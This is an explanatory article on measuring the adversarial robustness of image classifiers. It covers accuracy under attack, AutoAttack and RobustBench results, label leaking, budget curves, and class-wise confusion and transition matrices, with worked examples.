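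Pan concludes that the one-step attack stops having any effect, so the network is really training on clean images. Earlier work by He et al. had argued against that view because the attack could make the network output a random label, which a meaningless pattern couldn't do. The two findings may describe different stages of training, since Pan measured the moment of collapse, while He et al. found that the response to random labels kept growing as training continued.

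Label information seems to be at least part of the cause, because removing it helps. The 2025 method estimates a pattern for each class and randomly adds it to or subtracts it from the training images before attacking them. In Pan and Yao's comparison on CIFAR-10, models trained this way were 49.99% accurate under AutoAttack, a demanding combination of four attacks. The best multi-step training method reached 50.49% but took 2.7 times as long.

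### Matching the loss to the score

Label leaking is a reason to distrust one-step tests, but it is a weaker argument against true labels in general, because most serious tests now use many steps. A few steps may still not be enough. After the collapse that Pan studied, measured accuracy rose to 86% under a three-step attack, although a ten-step attack defeated the network. Accuracy that is higher under attack than on clean images always means that the attack is faulty.

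For other tests, the attack's loss should use the same label as the score. Suppose two attackers each cause the classifier to mislabel 600 of the 800 images it initially classified correctly in the 1,000-image example, but use different losses on the other 200.

| | True-label loss | Predicted-label loss |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | 600 | 600 |
| Same wrong class | 170 | 20 |
| Another wrong class | 28 | 90 |
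| Repaired | 2 | 90 |
| Error rate under attack | 79.8% | 71.0% |
| Fooling rate | 63.0% | 78.0% |
| Conditional success rate | 75% | 75% |

Each attack looks stronger under the score that matches its loss. Building the attack on predicted labels but reporting accuracy against true labels makes the model look more robust than it is, because the attack corrects some of the model's mistakes. Building it on true labels but scoring it against clean predictions makes the predictions look more stable than they are. The conditional success rate doesn't depend on which loss the attacker uses.

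A mismatch can easily happen by accident when an attack function in a code library treats the label as optional. If the function receives no label, it must either stop with an error or take a label from the model's output, usually the predicted class. A researcher who plans to score against true labels should therefore pass them to the attack. To check what a function does by default, the researcher can turn off any random start and run the function on a misclassified image three times: with no label, with the true label and with the predicted label. If the first result matches the third but not the second, the default is the predicted label.

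## Total accuracy under attack

Total accuracy under attack is the share of all test images to which the model still gives the true label after the attack. It is one minus the error rate under attack, and many papers call it robust accuracy. An attack lowers it by breaking correct predictions and raises it by repairing wrong ones:

Accuracy under attack = clean accuracy − share broken + share repaired

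In the 1,000-image example, that is 80% − 60% + 3% = 23%. The 170 images that were wrong both before and after the attack don't affect the change in accuracy.

If the experimenter attacks only the images that the model originally classified correctly, the attack repairs no errors, and accuracy under attack is clean accuracy × (1 − conditional success rate), or 20%. The 30 repaired images account for the three-point gap, and the lower figure is closer to the worst case.

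*RobustBench*, the main public benchmark, attacks only the images that a model initially classifies correctly. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain it as a leaderboard of defended classifiers and a collection of the models. Its documentation includes a short run on 50 CIFAR-10 images, of which the model classified 46 correctly, a clean accuracy of 92%. The first attack caused errors on 19 of those 46, leaving 27. The second attack was run only on those 27 and caused one more error. The final accuracy was 26 out of 50, or 52%. The four images misclassified at the start were never attacked, so they could not become correct.

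### Why clean accuracy belongs next to it

A model with 50% accuracy under attack might be right on 90% of clean images or on only 55%, so most papers on defences report both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Bunzel (2026) argues in *VanillaBench* that this is not enough, because few readers know how an undefended model would score on the same clean images. He compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with undefended ones.

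| Test set and L∞ budget | Defended models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean clean accuracy lost against an ordinary network of the same or similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The last column is approximate for the two CIFAR sets because more than half of their comparisons use a related design instead of the same one. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points, but that figure is based on ten models.

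Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. If a share q of the images reaching a classifier have been attacked, its overall accuracy is

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × accuracy under attack

The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, which is defended, scores 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack, compared with 94.78% and 0% for the undefended model in the same table. The defended model is more accurate overall once about 1.5% of images are attacked. Against the best undefended CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, which scores 99.5% on clean images, the break-even point is about 7%, assuming that the attack defeats that model completely. The same calculation for CIFAR-100 gives 33%, so an undefended model is the better choice there if few attacks are expected.

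### The accuracy, the drop and the ratio

Researchers summarise the damage in three ways: accuracy under attack, the drop from clean accuracy in percentage points, and the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy. In the 1,000-image example these are 23%, 57 points and 29%. If the experimenter never attacks images the classifier already gets wrong, the ratio equals one minus the conditional success rate.

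All three summaries always rank attacks on a single model in the same order, because the clean accuracy is fixed, but their rankings can differ when several models are compared. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table lists two networks of the same design next to each other, under the names Rebuffi and Gowal.

| | Rebuffi, 2021 | Gowal, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 92.23% | 88.74% |
| Accuracy under attack | 66.56% | 66.10% |
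| Drop | 25.67 points | 22.64 points |
| Ratio | 72.2% | 74.5% |

The Rebuffi network is more accurate on clean images and slightly more accurate on attacked ones, so it is the better choice for any mixture of the two. Yet the Gowal network has the smaller drop and the higher ratio, because its clean accuracy was lower to begin with. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every image the same label has a drop of zero and a ratio of 100%.

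The drop and the ratio can also rank models differently. The leading CIFAR-100 model falls from 75.22% to 42.66%, a drop of 32.6 points and a ratio of 57%. A model lower in the table falls from 60.86% to 30.03%, which is a smaller drop, at 30.8 points, but a worse ratio, at 49%. Both measures describe how fragile a model's correct answers are, and neither is a safe basis for choosing a model.

Some papers combine clean accuracy and accuracy under attack into one score. *Robust Alignment* (2026) uses their mean, which amounts to assuming that half of all images are attacked. Its tables include two CIFAR-10 training methods, AWP and SOVR, whose ranking depends on the type of mean used. AWP reaches 81.11% on clean images and 50.09% under attack, while SOVR reaches 81.90% and 49.40%. SOVR has the higher arithmetic mean, 65.65% against 65.60%, but AWP has the higher harmonic mean, 61.93% against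 61.63%, because the harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower of the two accuracies. Reporting the two accuracies separately avoids having to choose a weighting.

### Surviving every attack in a set

A single attack can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the model's robustness, so a high accuracy under one attack proves little. The stricter practice is to run several and count an image as correct only if the model gets it right under all of them. With x'ₖ as the image that attack k produces,

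Worst-case accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1{f(x'ₖ) = y for every attack k}

Total accuracy under attack can't be higher than the accuracy under the most damaging single attack, and may be much lower. Two attacks that each leave 50% of images correctly classified could together leave anything from 0% to 50%, depending on how many of the same images they cause the model to misclassify. The calculation assumes an attacker who can try every method on every image and keep whichever works. That is realistic for someone with a copy of the model, but less so for someone who can send it only a few queries.

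The usual set of attacks is AutoAttack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it as a combination of four attacks that need no tuning by the user. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that start with a step of twice the budget. When progress stalls, they halve the step and continue from the best point so far. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes and checks the model's scores, for up to 5,000 queries per image.

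The two gradient attacks differ in their loss. One uses cross-entropy, which fails when a model is extremely confident. Suppose the logits are 10 for the true class, 8 for the next and 5 for the third. The true class has a probability of 88%, and the gradient is useful. If a developer multiplies all the logits by 100, the model's answers stay the same, but the probability rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient to zero, so the attacker no longer knows which way to go. Croce and Hein's alternative divides one difference between logits by another:

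Loss = −(true-class logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

Here the loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4, and multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change it. The loss becomes positive only when the model's answer is wrong. AutoAttack uses a version that targets nine wrong classes, one at a time.

Croce and Hein tested 49 defended models that contained no randomness. AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the figure reported in the original paper for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Four of the CIFAR-10 defences, from teams led by Madry, Wang, Xiao and Pang, show why testing with one attack isn't enough. The perturbation budget for these four was 8/255 or very close to it.

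| Defence | Clean | Gradient, cross-entropy | Gradient, ratio loss | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Wang | 92.8% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% | 58.6% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |

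Madry's defence, plain adversarial training, gave similar results under the three attacks that use gradients. For the other three defences, the weakest and strongest attacks differed by at least 33 points. FAB did not lower the accuracy of Xiao's model, but the attack without gradients turned most of its correct answers into wrong ones, a sign that the defence had made the gradients useless without making the model much more robust. The gradient attack with the ratio loss was the most dependable single attack, never more than 12 points behind the best one, while the cross-entropy version was once 89 points behind.

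Adding attacks to the set cannot raise worst-case accuracy, so this figure is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against a perfect attacker. Two models' figures are comparable only if both were tested against the same set of attacks.

### The leading figures in 2026

AutoAttack remains the standard test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark of its kind. RobustBench uses it for every model, with these leaders:

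| Test set | L∞ budget | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the same two models in first place. RobustBench tests on 5,000 ImageNet images, and the runner-up there, at 59.56%, is only six images behind. That gap of 0.12 points is well below the sampling error of about 0.7 points.

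Which model leads on CIFAR-10 depends on which attacks are counted. Bunzel names a different model, MeanSparse, as the most robust, with 75.28%, whereas RobustBench's table gives it 73.10% and second place. The figures probably differ because the leaderboard stores two numbers for each model. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) explains that these are the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Bunzel used the AutoAttack numbers. Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to submit attacks designed for a particular defence, and rank models by the lowest accuracy found. If such an attack lowered MeanSparse's accuracy by about two points, both figures are correct, and ranking by AutoAttack alone would have put the wrong model first.

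Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, report 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, more than 11 points above the RobustBench leader, and 83.9% on clean images. They used the same perturbation budget and also tested on 5,000 images. They trained a billion-parameter model on about a billion web images, using captions where there were no class labels. To reduce computation, they did most of the training with weak attacks on images only 84 pixels wide, then finished with stronger attacks on larger images. The model isn't in RobustBench's table, but 71.0% is a better indication of what adversarial training can achieve on ImageNet than the table's top result.

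*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but its model's output varies randomly from one run to the next. RobustBench excludes such models, along with those whose gradients are generally zero and those that run an optimisation loop for each image, because these features often hinder gradient attacks without making the model much more robust. The 76.63% comes from AutoAttack's version for random models, which averages 20 gradients at each step to cancel the noise. The figure still calls for caution, because when Croce and Hein used this version to retest nine randomised results, all nine came out lower than reported, one falling from 52.8% to 26.3%.

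Even a perfect model might not reach 100% on CIFAR-10, because some attacked images no longer show their original object. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which introduced the leading model, estimates human accuracy on the attacked test set at about 90%. It also projects that model accuracy will level off near that value, even with larger models and better training data. If the practical limit is near 90%, the leading model is about 17 points below it, compared with 26 points below 100%. The human estimate relies on the same few judges as the study's count of unrecognisable images.

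### Accuracy at every budget

A single budget can be too large or too small to separate the models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, which made it useless for ranking them, so the paper used a gentler test. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests each model at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255.

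The curve of accuracy against the budget starts at the clean accuracy. It could never rise against a perfect attacker, because every change allowed at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one. If a measured curve rises, as it did for the network with label leaking, the attack has missed changes that would have caused errors.

The curve has a simple relation to individual images. Each image has a smallest change that makes the model wrong, which is zero if the model is wrong already. The accuracy at budget ε is the share of images whose smallest change is larger than ε. Suppose two models face five images:

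| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that succeeds, per image | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0, 1, 5, 5, 6 |
| Clean accuracy | 100% | 80% |
| Accuracy at budget 2 | 100% | 60% |
| Accuracy at budget 4 | 0% | 60% |
| Accuracy at budget 8 | 0% | 0% |

The curves cross at a budget of 3, so the first model is more accurate under attack at a budget of 2 and the second is more accurate at 4. The area under the whole curve equals the average of the smallest changes, which is 3 for the first model and 3.4 for the second. But the area depends on where the curve stops. If the curves are cut off at a budget of 4, the areas are 3 and 2.6, which reverses the ranking. A researcher who reports an area should therefore say which budgets it covers, and preferably print the curve.

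The lower envelope of several attacks' curves follows the lowest curve at each budget. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, used it to compare 576 attacks, nearly all of them new. They split known attacks into components, such as the loss, the random start and the optimiser, and recombined them in every possible way. Their budgets included computing time as well as the size of the change. They ranked each attack by the area between its curve and the envelope, so an attack that was best at every budget would score zero. The ranking changed with the dataset, the type of budget and whether the model had adversarial training, which is another reason not to rely on one favourite attack.

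The envelope is less strict than worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if it survives every attack. If one attack breaks half of the images at some budget and a second breaks the other half, the envelope is at 50% but worst-case accuracy is 0%. In practice the two can be close. In Croce and Hein's main results, worst-case accuracy was never more than 2.2 points below the accuracy under the best single attack.

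The number of attack steps can matter as much as the size of the perturbation. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised the number of steps from 10 to 200 at a fixed perturbation budget. They tested 42 pretrained networks on 994 images from 100 ImageNet classes and measured the share of images initially classified correctly that remained so under attack. With the extra steps, this share fell from 60.1% to 8.4% for one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, but by only 2 points for another, DINO ViT-S/16.

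The 10-step result did not predict which networks would lose the most accuracy later. Its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006, where 1 would be a perfect match in order and 0 no relation. A better predictor was how much more damage the 10-step attack did than a single step, measured against the damage expected from the gradient at the clean image. Its correlation with the later loss was 0.81. If 10 steps do much more damage than one, further steps will probably do more still. This predictor is useful because the full 200-step test took 41 hours of processor time, compared with about 2 for the 10-step test. Seventeen of the networks lost at least 20 points. If there were time to retest only 11 networks, choosing those with the highest values of this predictor would catch 11 of the 17, while choosing those with the highest 10-step scores would catch 5.

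### Classes of different sizes

Total accuracy is an average of the accuracies for each class, weighted by the number of images:

Total accuracy = Σ (images in class / all images) × accuracy in class

A large class can therefore hide what happens to a small one. Suppose a test set has 900 images of one class and 100 of another, and two models face the same attack.

| Under attack | First model | Second model |
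|---|---|---|
| Right in the class of 900 | 720 (80%) | 585 (65%) |
| Right in the class of 100 | 0 (0%) | 60 (60%) |
| Total accuracy | 72% | 64.5% |
| Mean of the two class accuracies | 40% | 62.5% |
| Worst class | 0% | 60% |

The first model has higher total accuracy under attack, although it misclassifies every image in the small class. Errors in that class can lower total accuracy by at most 10 points, the same drop as misclassifying one in nine images in the large class.

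Total accuracy is the right measure if the test set has the same mix of classes as the images in actual use and every mistake is equally serious. The mean of the class accuracies is better if the test set's class proportions are accidental. Accuracy on the worst class matters most when the attacker can choose what to present. A smuggler who knows that a scanner is easy to fool about one kind of object will bring that kind, so the scanner's accuracy on other objects won't matter.

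CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each of its ten classes, so its total accuracy and mean class accuracy are the same. But a total accuracy of 73.71% could still mean 0% in one class and an average of 81.9% in the other nine. RobustBench doesn't show how evenly accuracy is spread across classes, because its record for each model lists only overall clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. Anyone can download the models and calculate the class accuracies, and an author who proposes a new defence could easily report them.

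Measuring worst-class accuracy takes far more images than measuring total accuracy. Five thousand ImageNet images spread over 1,000 classes make about five per class. A model that was right 60% of the time in every class would still get every image wrong in about ten classes by chance, so its measured worst-class accuracy would be 0%. Even with the full validation set's 50 images per class, each class's accuracy would have a standard error of about 7 points.

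## Confusion matrices under attack

Per-class accuracy shows how many images of each class the model misclassifies under attack, but not which classes it predicts instead. A table with one cell for every pair of classes shows these predictions. A confusion matrix, which corresponds to measuring success against the true label, has true classes as rows and predictions under attack as columns. A transition matrix has the same columns, but its rows are the clean predictions, which are the standard for success in that case.

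### Building both tables

The researcher saves three labels for each test image: the true label y, the clean prediction f(x) and the attacked prediction f(x'). In the confusion matrix under attack, the image adds one to row y, column f(x'). In the transition matrix, it adds one to row f(x), column f(x'). If the model classifies a photograph of a cat as a dog before the attack and as a ship after it, the photograph goes in the cat row of the first matrix and the dog row of the second.

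Suppose the 1,000 images in the earlier example are 400 cats, 400 dogs and 200 ships. The clean confusion matrix is:

| True class | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted ship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 300 | 80 | 20 | 400 |
| Dog | 70 | 320 | 10 | 400 |
| Ship | 10 | 10 | 180 | 200 |

After the attack, the confusion matrix is:

| True class | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted ship | Total |
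|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74 | 278 | 48 | 400 |
| Dog | 295 | 53 | 52 | 400 |
| Ship | 58 | 39 | 103 | 200 |

The transition matrix for the same attack is:

| Clean prediction | Attacked: cat | Attacked: dog | Attacked: ship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 108 | 235 | 37 | 380 |
| Dog | 264 | 96 | 50 | 410 |
| Ship | 55 | 39 | 116 | 210 |

The confusion matrix's diagonal adds up to 74 + 53 + 103 = 230 images, so total accuracy under attack is 23%. The cells off the transition matrix's diagonal add up to 680 images, so the fooling rate is 68%. Both match the figures from the five groups. Both diagonals include the 200 images that stayed correct. The confusion matrix's diagonal also includes the 30 repaired images, and the transition matrix's also includes the 120 that kept the same wrong class.

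### Why one table can't replace the other

An attack can change individual predictions without changing the confusion matrix. For example, a model might classify one photograph of a cat as a cat and another as a dog. If an attack swaps these two predictions, both have changed, but the cat row still contains one "cat" and one "dog".

The transition matrix has the opposite gap, because it doesn't record true labels. Suppose the model classifies images of a cat and a dog both as "cat", and the attack changes one of the answers to "dog". The transition matrix is the same whether the attack changes the answer for the dog, which leaves both answers right, or the answer for the cat, which leaves both wrong.

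The clean and attacked confusion matrices together put bounds on the fooling rate. In the example, the number of cats classified as cats fell from 300 to 74, so at least 226 predictions for cats changed. The same calculation gives at least 267 for dogs and 77 for ships, which brings the total to at least 57% of all images. The model classified 180 of the 200 ships correctly before the attack and 103 after it, so at least 83 ships were classified correctly both times and their predictions did not change. The fooling rate therefore lies between 57% and 91.7%, a range too wide for the two confusion matrices to replace the transition matrix.

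If the test includes only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, f(x) equals y for every image and the two tables are the same.

### Percentages and the clean table

Most published matrices are row-normalised, so each cell is a percentage of its row total. In the attacked matrix, the cat row becomes 18.5%, 69.5% and 12%. This makes classes of different sizes easier to compare, but hides how many images each percentage represents. The attack left 29% of ships classified as cats and 13% of dogs classified as ships, but these are similar numbers of images, 58 and 52. Readers also can't calculate total accuracy from the percentages alone. The diagonal averages 27.8%, while total accuracy is 23%, because the classes differ in size. Printing the row totals next to the percentages solves both problems.

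An attacked matrix should also be shown beside a clean one, because some of the confusion existed before the attack. The attacked matrix has 278 cats classified as dogs, and the clean matrix has 80. The difference of 198 is a net figure, because the attack moved 228 cats into that cell and 30 of the original 80 out of it. Counting these movements requires each image's true label, clean prediction and attacked prediction.

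Readers should also check whether a table puts the true classes in its rows or its columns, because this changes what a large column total means. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, put the true classes in the columns and set the diagonal to zero. Each column then adds up to the error rate of one class, and the largest total is the error rate of the worst class.

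### Weak rows, heavy columns and asymmetric pairs

A weak row has a small diagonal entry after the attack, which means the attack easily breaks that class. In the example, the model still classifies 13% of dogs correctly after the attack, compared with 52% of ships. The attack caused most of this difference, since the model classified 80% of dogs and 90% of ships correctly in the clean table.

A confusion matrix can show which classes are most vulnerable only if the attack leaves some images correctly classified. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that under a 40-step attack on ImageNet, an ordinary network had high error rates that varied little between classes, while the error rates of adversarially trained networks varied much more. The attack may have been too strong to reveal differences between classes in the ordinary network.

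A heavy column is a class that receives many images from other classes. The best way to identify one is to compare the column's total with its total in the clean table. In the example, the totals change from 380, 410 and 210 to 427, 370 and 203. There is no heavy column even though 680 predictions changed, because most of the changes were between cat and dog, in both directions. By contrast, *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) describes adversarially trained networks that misclassified images from several classes as the same class. The networks classified land cover in images that record many wavelengths of light, and on one dataset they mislabeled other classes, especially "Bare soil", as "Meadows". The same study found no such concentration on ordinary photographs.

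In an asymmetric pair, images move from one class to the other much more often than the reverse. This can happen if many images of the first class lie close to the boundary between the two, while images of the second lie far from it. How asymmetric a pair looks depends on whether the reader compares counts or percentages. In the example, 29% of ships end up as cats and 12% of cats end up as ships, but the counts are 58 and 48.

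### Handwritten digits under one step and under forty

Non-targeted attacks don't spread their errors evenly over the wrong classes. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, attacked all 10,000 MNIST test digits with one gradient sign step at a budget of 0.2 and published the full ten-by-ten matrix. They define success as a changed prediction, but their row totals match the true count of each digit. The difference hardly matters on MNIST, because ordinary networks misclassify so few clean digits.

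*Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2020) includes a similar matrix for a different MNIST network, attacked with 40 steps of projected gradient descent at a budget of 0.3. That matrix covers only successful attacks, so the bracketed percentages below are shares of successful attacks for both matrices.

| True digit | One step: attack failed | One step: commonest wrong answer | 40 steps: commonest wrong answer |
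|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 5 (73%) | 6 (39%) |
| 1 | 0.5% | 8 (53%) | 7 (33%) |
| 2 | 22.9% | 5 (44%) | 7 (26%) |
| 3 | 17.8% | 5 (33%) | 5 (77%) |
| 4 | 4.8% | 8 (60%) | 9 (54%) |
| 5 | 13.5% | 8 (39%) | 9 (39%) |
| 6 | 4.1% | 8 (32%) | 5 (66%) |
| 7 | 11.7% | 8 (44%) | 3 (39%) |
| 8 | 15.8% | 5 (45%) | 3 (38%) |
| 9 | 0.9% | 2 (34%) | 4 (48%) |

The one-step attack succeeds most often on the digits 1 and 9. When Wei and colleagues cut the perturbation budget to 0.05, the success rate fell below 35% for every digit, but 1 and 9 were still among the easiest to attack.

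Predictions in the one-step matrix are also concentrated in three columns. Classes 8, 5 and 2 received 71% of all predictions, while 6 received less than 2%. The network classified about 2,860 of the 10,000 attacked images as 8, though only 974 were 8s. Many pairs of classes are very asymmetric. For example, the attack turned 69% of the 0s into 5s, but only 5% of the 5s into 0s.

The 40-step attack gives different results. The most common wrong answer stays the same for only one digit, 3, and these answers are spread over six classes instead of three. Many of them look like the original digit, such as 9 for 4 and 7 for 1. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the easiest way to change the classification is to reuse the strokes already there. A single long step may be too crude for that. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, an image of a 1 was classified as a 7 at a budget of 0.1 and as an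 8 at 0.2. The two experiments also used different networks and budgets, so the number of steps may not explain the whole difference. Still, a matrix describes only one attack on one model, so it doesn't show in general which digits look alike.

### One pixel on CIFAR-10

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes an attack that can change only one pixel, but to any colour. The attack needs only the model's output probabilities. It starts with 400 candidate pixels, combines them to make new candidates, and keeps whichever work better, for up to 100 rounds. Su and colleagues tested it on three networks, with 500 images for each, and targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn. They counted a non-targeted success if any of the nine attempts worked.

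The experiments used two versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. The first, from the competition site Kaggle, included blurred, rotated and otherwise altered pictures. Each network's own predictions served as the true labels for this version, so its tables of class pairs are transition matrices rather than confusion matrices. From the original test set, the experiments used only correctly classified images, for which the two kinds of matrix are the same.

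Cats and dogs were a vulnerable pair on both test sets. Changing a single pixel often caused a cat to be classified as a dog but hardly ever as an automobile. For most pairs of classes, misclassification was roughly as common in one direction as in the other. One exception on the original test set was that ships were often misclassified as airplanes, but airplanes were seldom misclassified as ships. On the Kaggle images, the exceptions differed from one network to another, so Su and colleagues thought an attacker would find them hard to exploit.

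The success rates varied more between tests than the main class pairs did. Between 64% and 73% of the Kaggle images had at least one successful attack, compared with 23% to 35% of the original images. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, later trained networks of the same three designs and measured one-pixel success rates of 12.8%, 21.0% and 43.4%. The highest rate was for VGG-16, which had been the least vulnerable design on the Kaggle images.

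Because Su and colleagues aimed at every class, one image could appear in several cells. On average, the attack could move a Kaggle image to about two other classes. *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026) defines a separate matrix in which each cell gives the share of one class's points that can reach another class within the budget. In its small artificial example, about 74% of the points in class 0 could reach class 1, about 14% could reach class 2, and none could reach class 3. These percentages don't have to add up to 100%. An ordinary confusion matrix records only one destination per image, so an empty cell doesn't prove that an attacker couldn't reach that class.

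The most common wrong labels don't always resemble the original class. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) reports that over 60% of its attacks on CIFAR-10 airplanes produced "bird" or "cat", though only the bird, when pictured in the sky, looks something like an airplane. The percentage is based on tens of thousands of generated images, not test photographs, so a few starting images could have strongly influenced it.

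### Adversarially trained models confuse related classes

With adversarial training, errors under attack stay more clearly within groups of similar classes. Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, compared two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, one with adversarial training and one without, under a 20-step attack at a budget of 8/255. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. In the adversarially trained network, the attack often changed one animal into another but almost never changed an animal into a vehicle or a vehicle into an animal. The separation between animals and vehicles was less clear in the ordinary network.

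Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, found the same kind of grouping in another adversarially trained network of that design. Most of the confusion was among cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs. Accuracy under attack was 21.2% for cats, compared with 71.9% for ships. Zhi and colleagues argue that a non-targeted attack moves an image to whichever class is easiest to reach, so the matrix shows which classes are close together for the model. A class with many near neighbours is then easier to attack than one with few.

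An attack on a robust model has to change what people see in the image, so making a cat look like a dog is much easier than making it look like a truck.

### Where attacked ImageNet images end up

ImageNet has many more closely related classes, including 130 for dogs and their relatives. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) studied which wrong classes networks assign to attacked images. They started with the 19,025 validation images from their earlier study, which all seven networks classified correctly. They attacked these images on one network, using projected gradient descent with a large budget of 38/255 and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small L2 change. They then tested the attacked images on the other networks. Both attacks aimed at a chosen class on the source network, but they counted any wrong answer from the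 target network as a non-targeted success, which gave 289,244 successful examples.

In 71.1% of these images, the new class was among the five that the target network had ranked most likely for the original image. The correct class was always first, so only four of the five were wrong classes. If all 999 wrong classes were equally likely, four of them would receive 0.4% of the images. The classes ranked second and third alone received 59.6%. (The paper's text also gives a count of 215,717 for the top five, which would be 74.6%, but its tables consistently use 71.1%.) The share was almost the same for the two attacks, at 71.5% and 70.5%.

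Ozbulak and colleagues also used ImageNet's class tree to measure how often an image stayed in its original group. Larger groups keep more of their images by chance, so the last column below gives the share that would stay if every wrong class were equally likely.

| Group | Classes | Successful examples | Stayed in the group | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living things | 410 | 147,621 | 90.0% | 40.9% |
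| Dogs and relatives | 130 | 53,294 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 22,402 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Snakes | 17 | 3,202 | 53.1% | 1.6% |
| Cats and relatives | 13 | 3,895 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Weapons | 7 | 914 | 16.4% | 0.6% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 2,814 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Among the smaller groups, the dog group has the highest percentage, but the cat group is further above chance, at about 43 times the chance rate compared with 7 for dogs. Mechanisms are barely above chance, probably because the tree groups them by what they do instead of how they look.

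These percentages give extra weight to images that are easy to attack, because one photograph could produce many successful examples. The average was 15 per photograph overall and 21 in the dog group. The source images were also relatively easy, so the figures may differ for harder photographs.

### Whether every change is equally harmful

The fooling rate and the error rate under attack treat a change from one breed of brown dog to another the same as a change from a dog to a truck. Ozbulak and colleagues question whether the first kind of change should count as an adversarial success, and they describe many of the changes in their study as plausible misclassifications. Some may not be mistakes, because the model's top five classes may include other objects in the photograph.

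Ignoring changes within a group would be a poor solution because it would dismiss the potentially dangerous change from "sidewinder" to "rock python". The class tree shows how closely classes are related, and a model's top five shows which classes it assigns the highest probabilities, but neither measures how harmful an error is.

Attackers can also cause more serious mistakes. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021) used photographs of 1,010 species and measured each mistake by the number of levels up the family tree to the common ancestor of the true and predicted species. Under an ordinary 50-step attack, an adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 29.64% to 11.07%, but the average mistake stayed at 3.25 levels. Attacks designed to push images into distant groups raised the average for successful attacks by 0.86 to 1.67 levels,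 though they succeeded less often. The mild mistakes in a non-targeted test therefore reflect the attack's objective and don't show that the model is safe from worse ones.

That unchanged average is also not very informative. The network had already misclassified about 70% of the images, and the researchers attacked only the others, so about four fifths of the mistakes after the attack had been there before it. If the new mistakes had been a full level worse, the overall average would have risen by only about 0.2. Jeanneret and colleagues also report an average for successful attacks alone, which avoids this problem.

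If a researcher knows how much harm each mistake does, the most direct approach is to give each cell a harm score, multiply it by the number of images in that cell, add up the results, and divide by the size of the test set. For a general benchmark such as ImageNet, nobody can say how much harm each mistake does, so it is better to report the usual success rate together with the share of changed predictions that leave the original group.

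### Summarising a thousand classes

A confusion matrix for 1,000 classes has a million cells. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images can fill at most one cell in 20, so printing the whole table is pointless.

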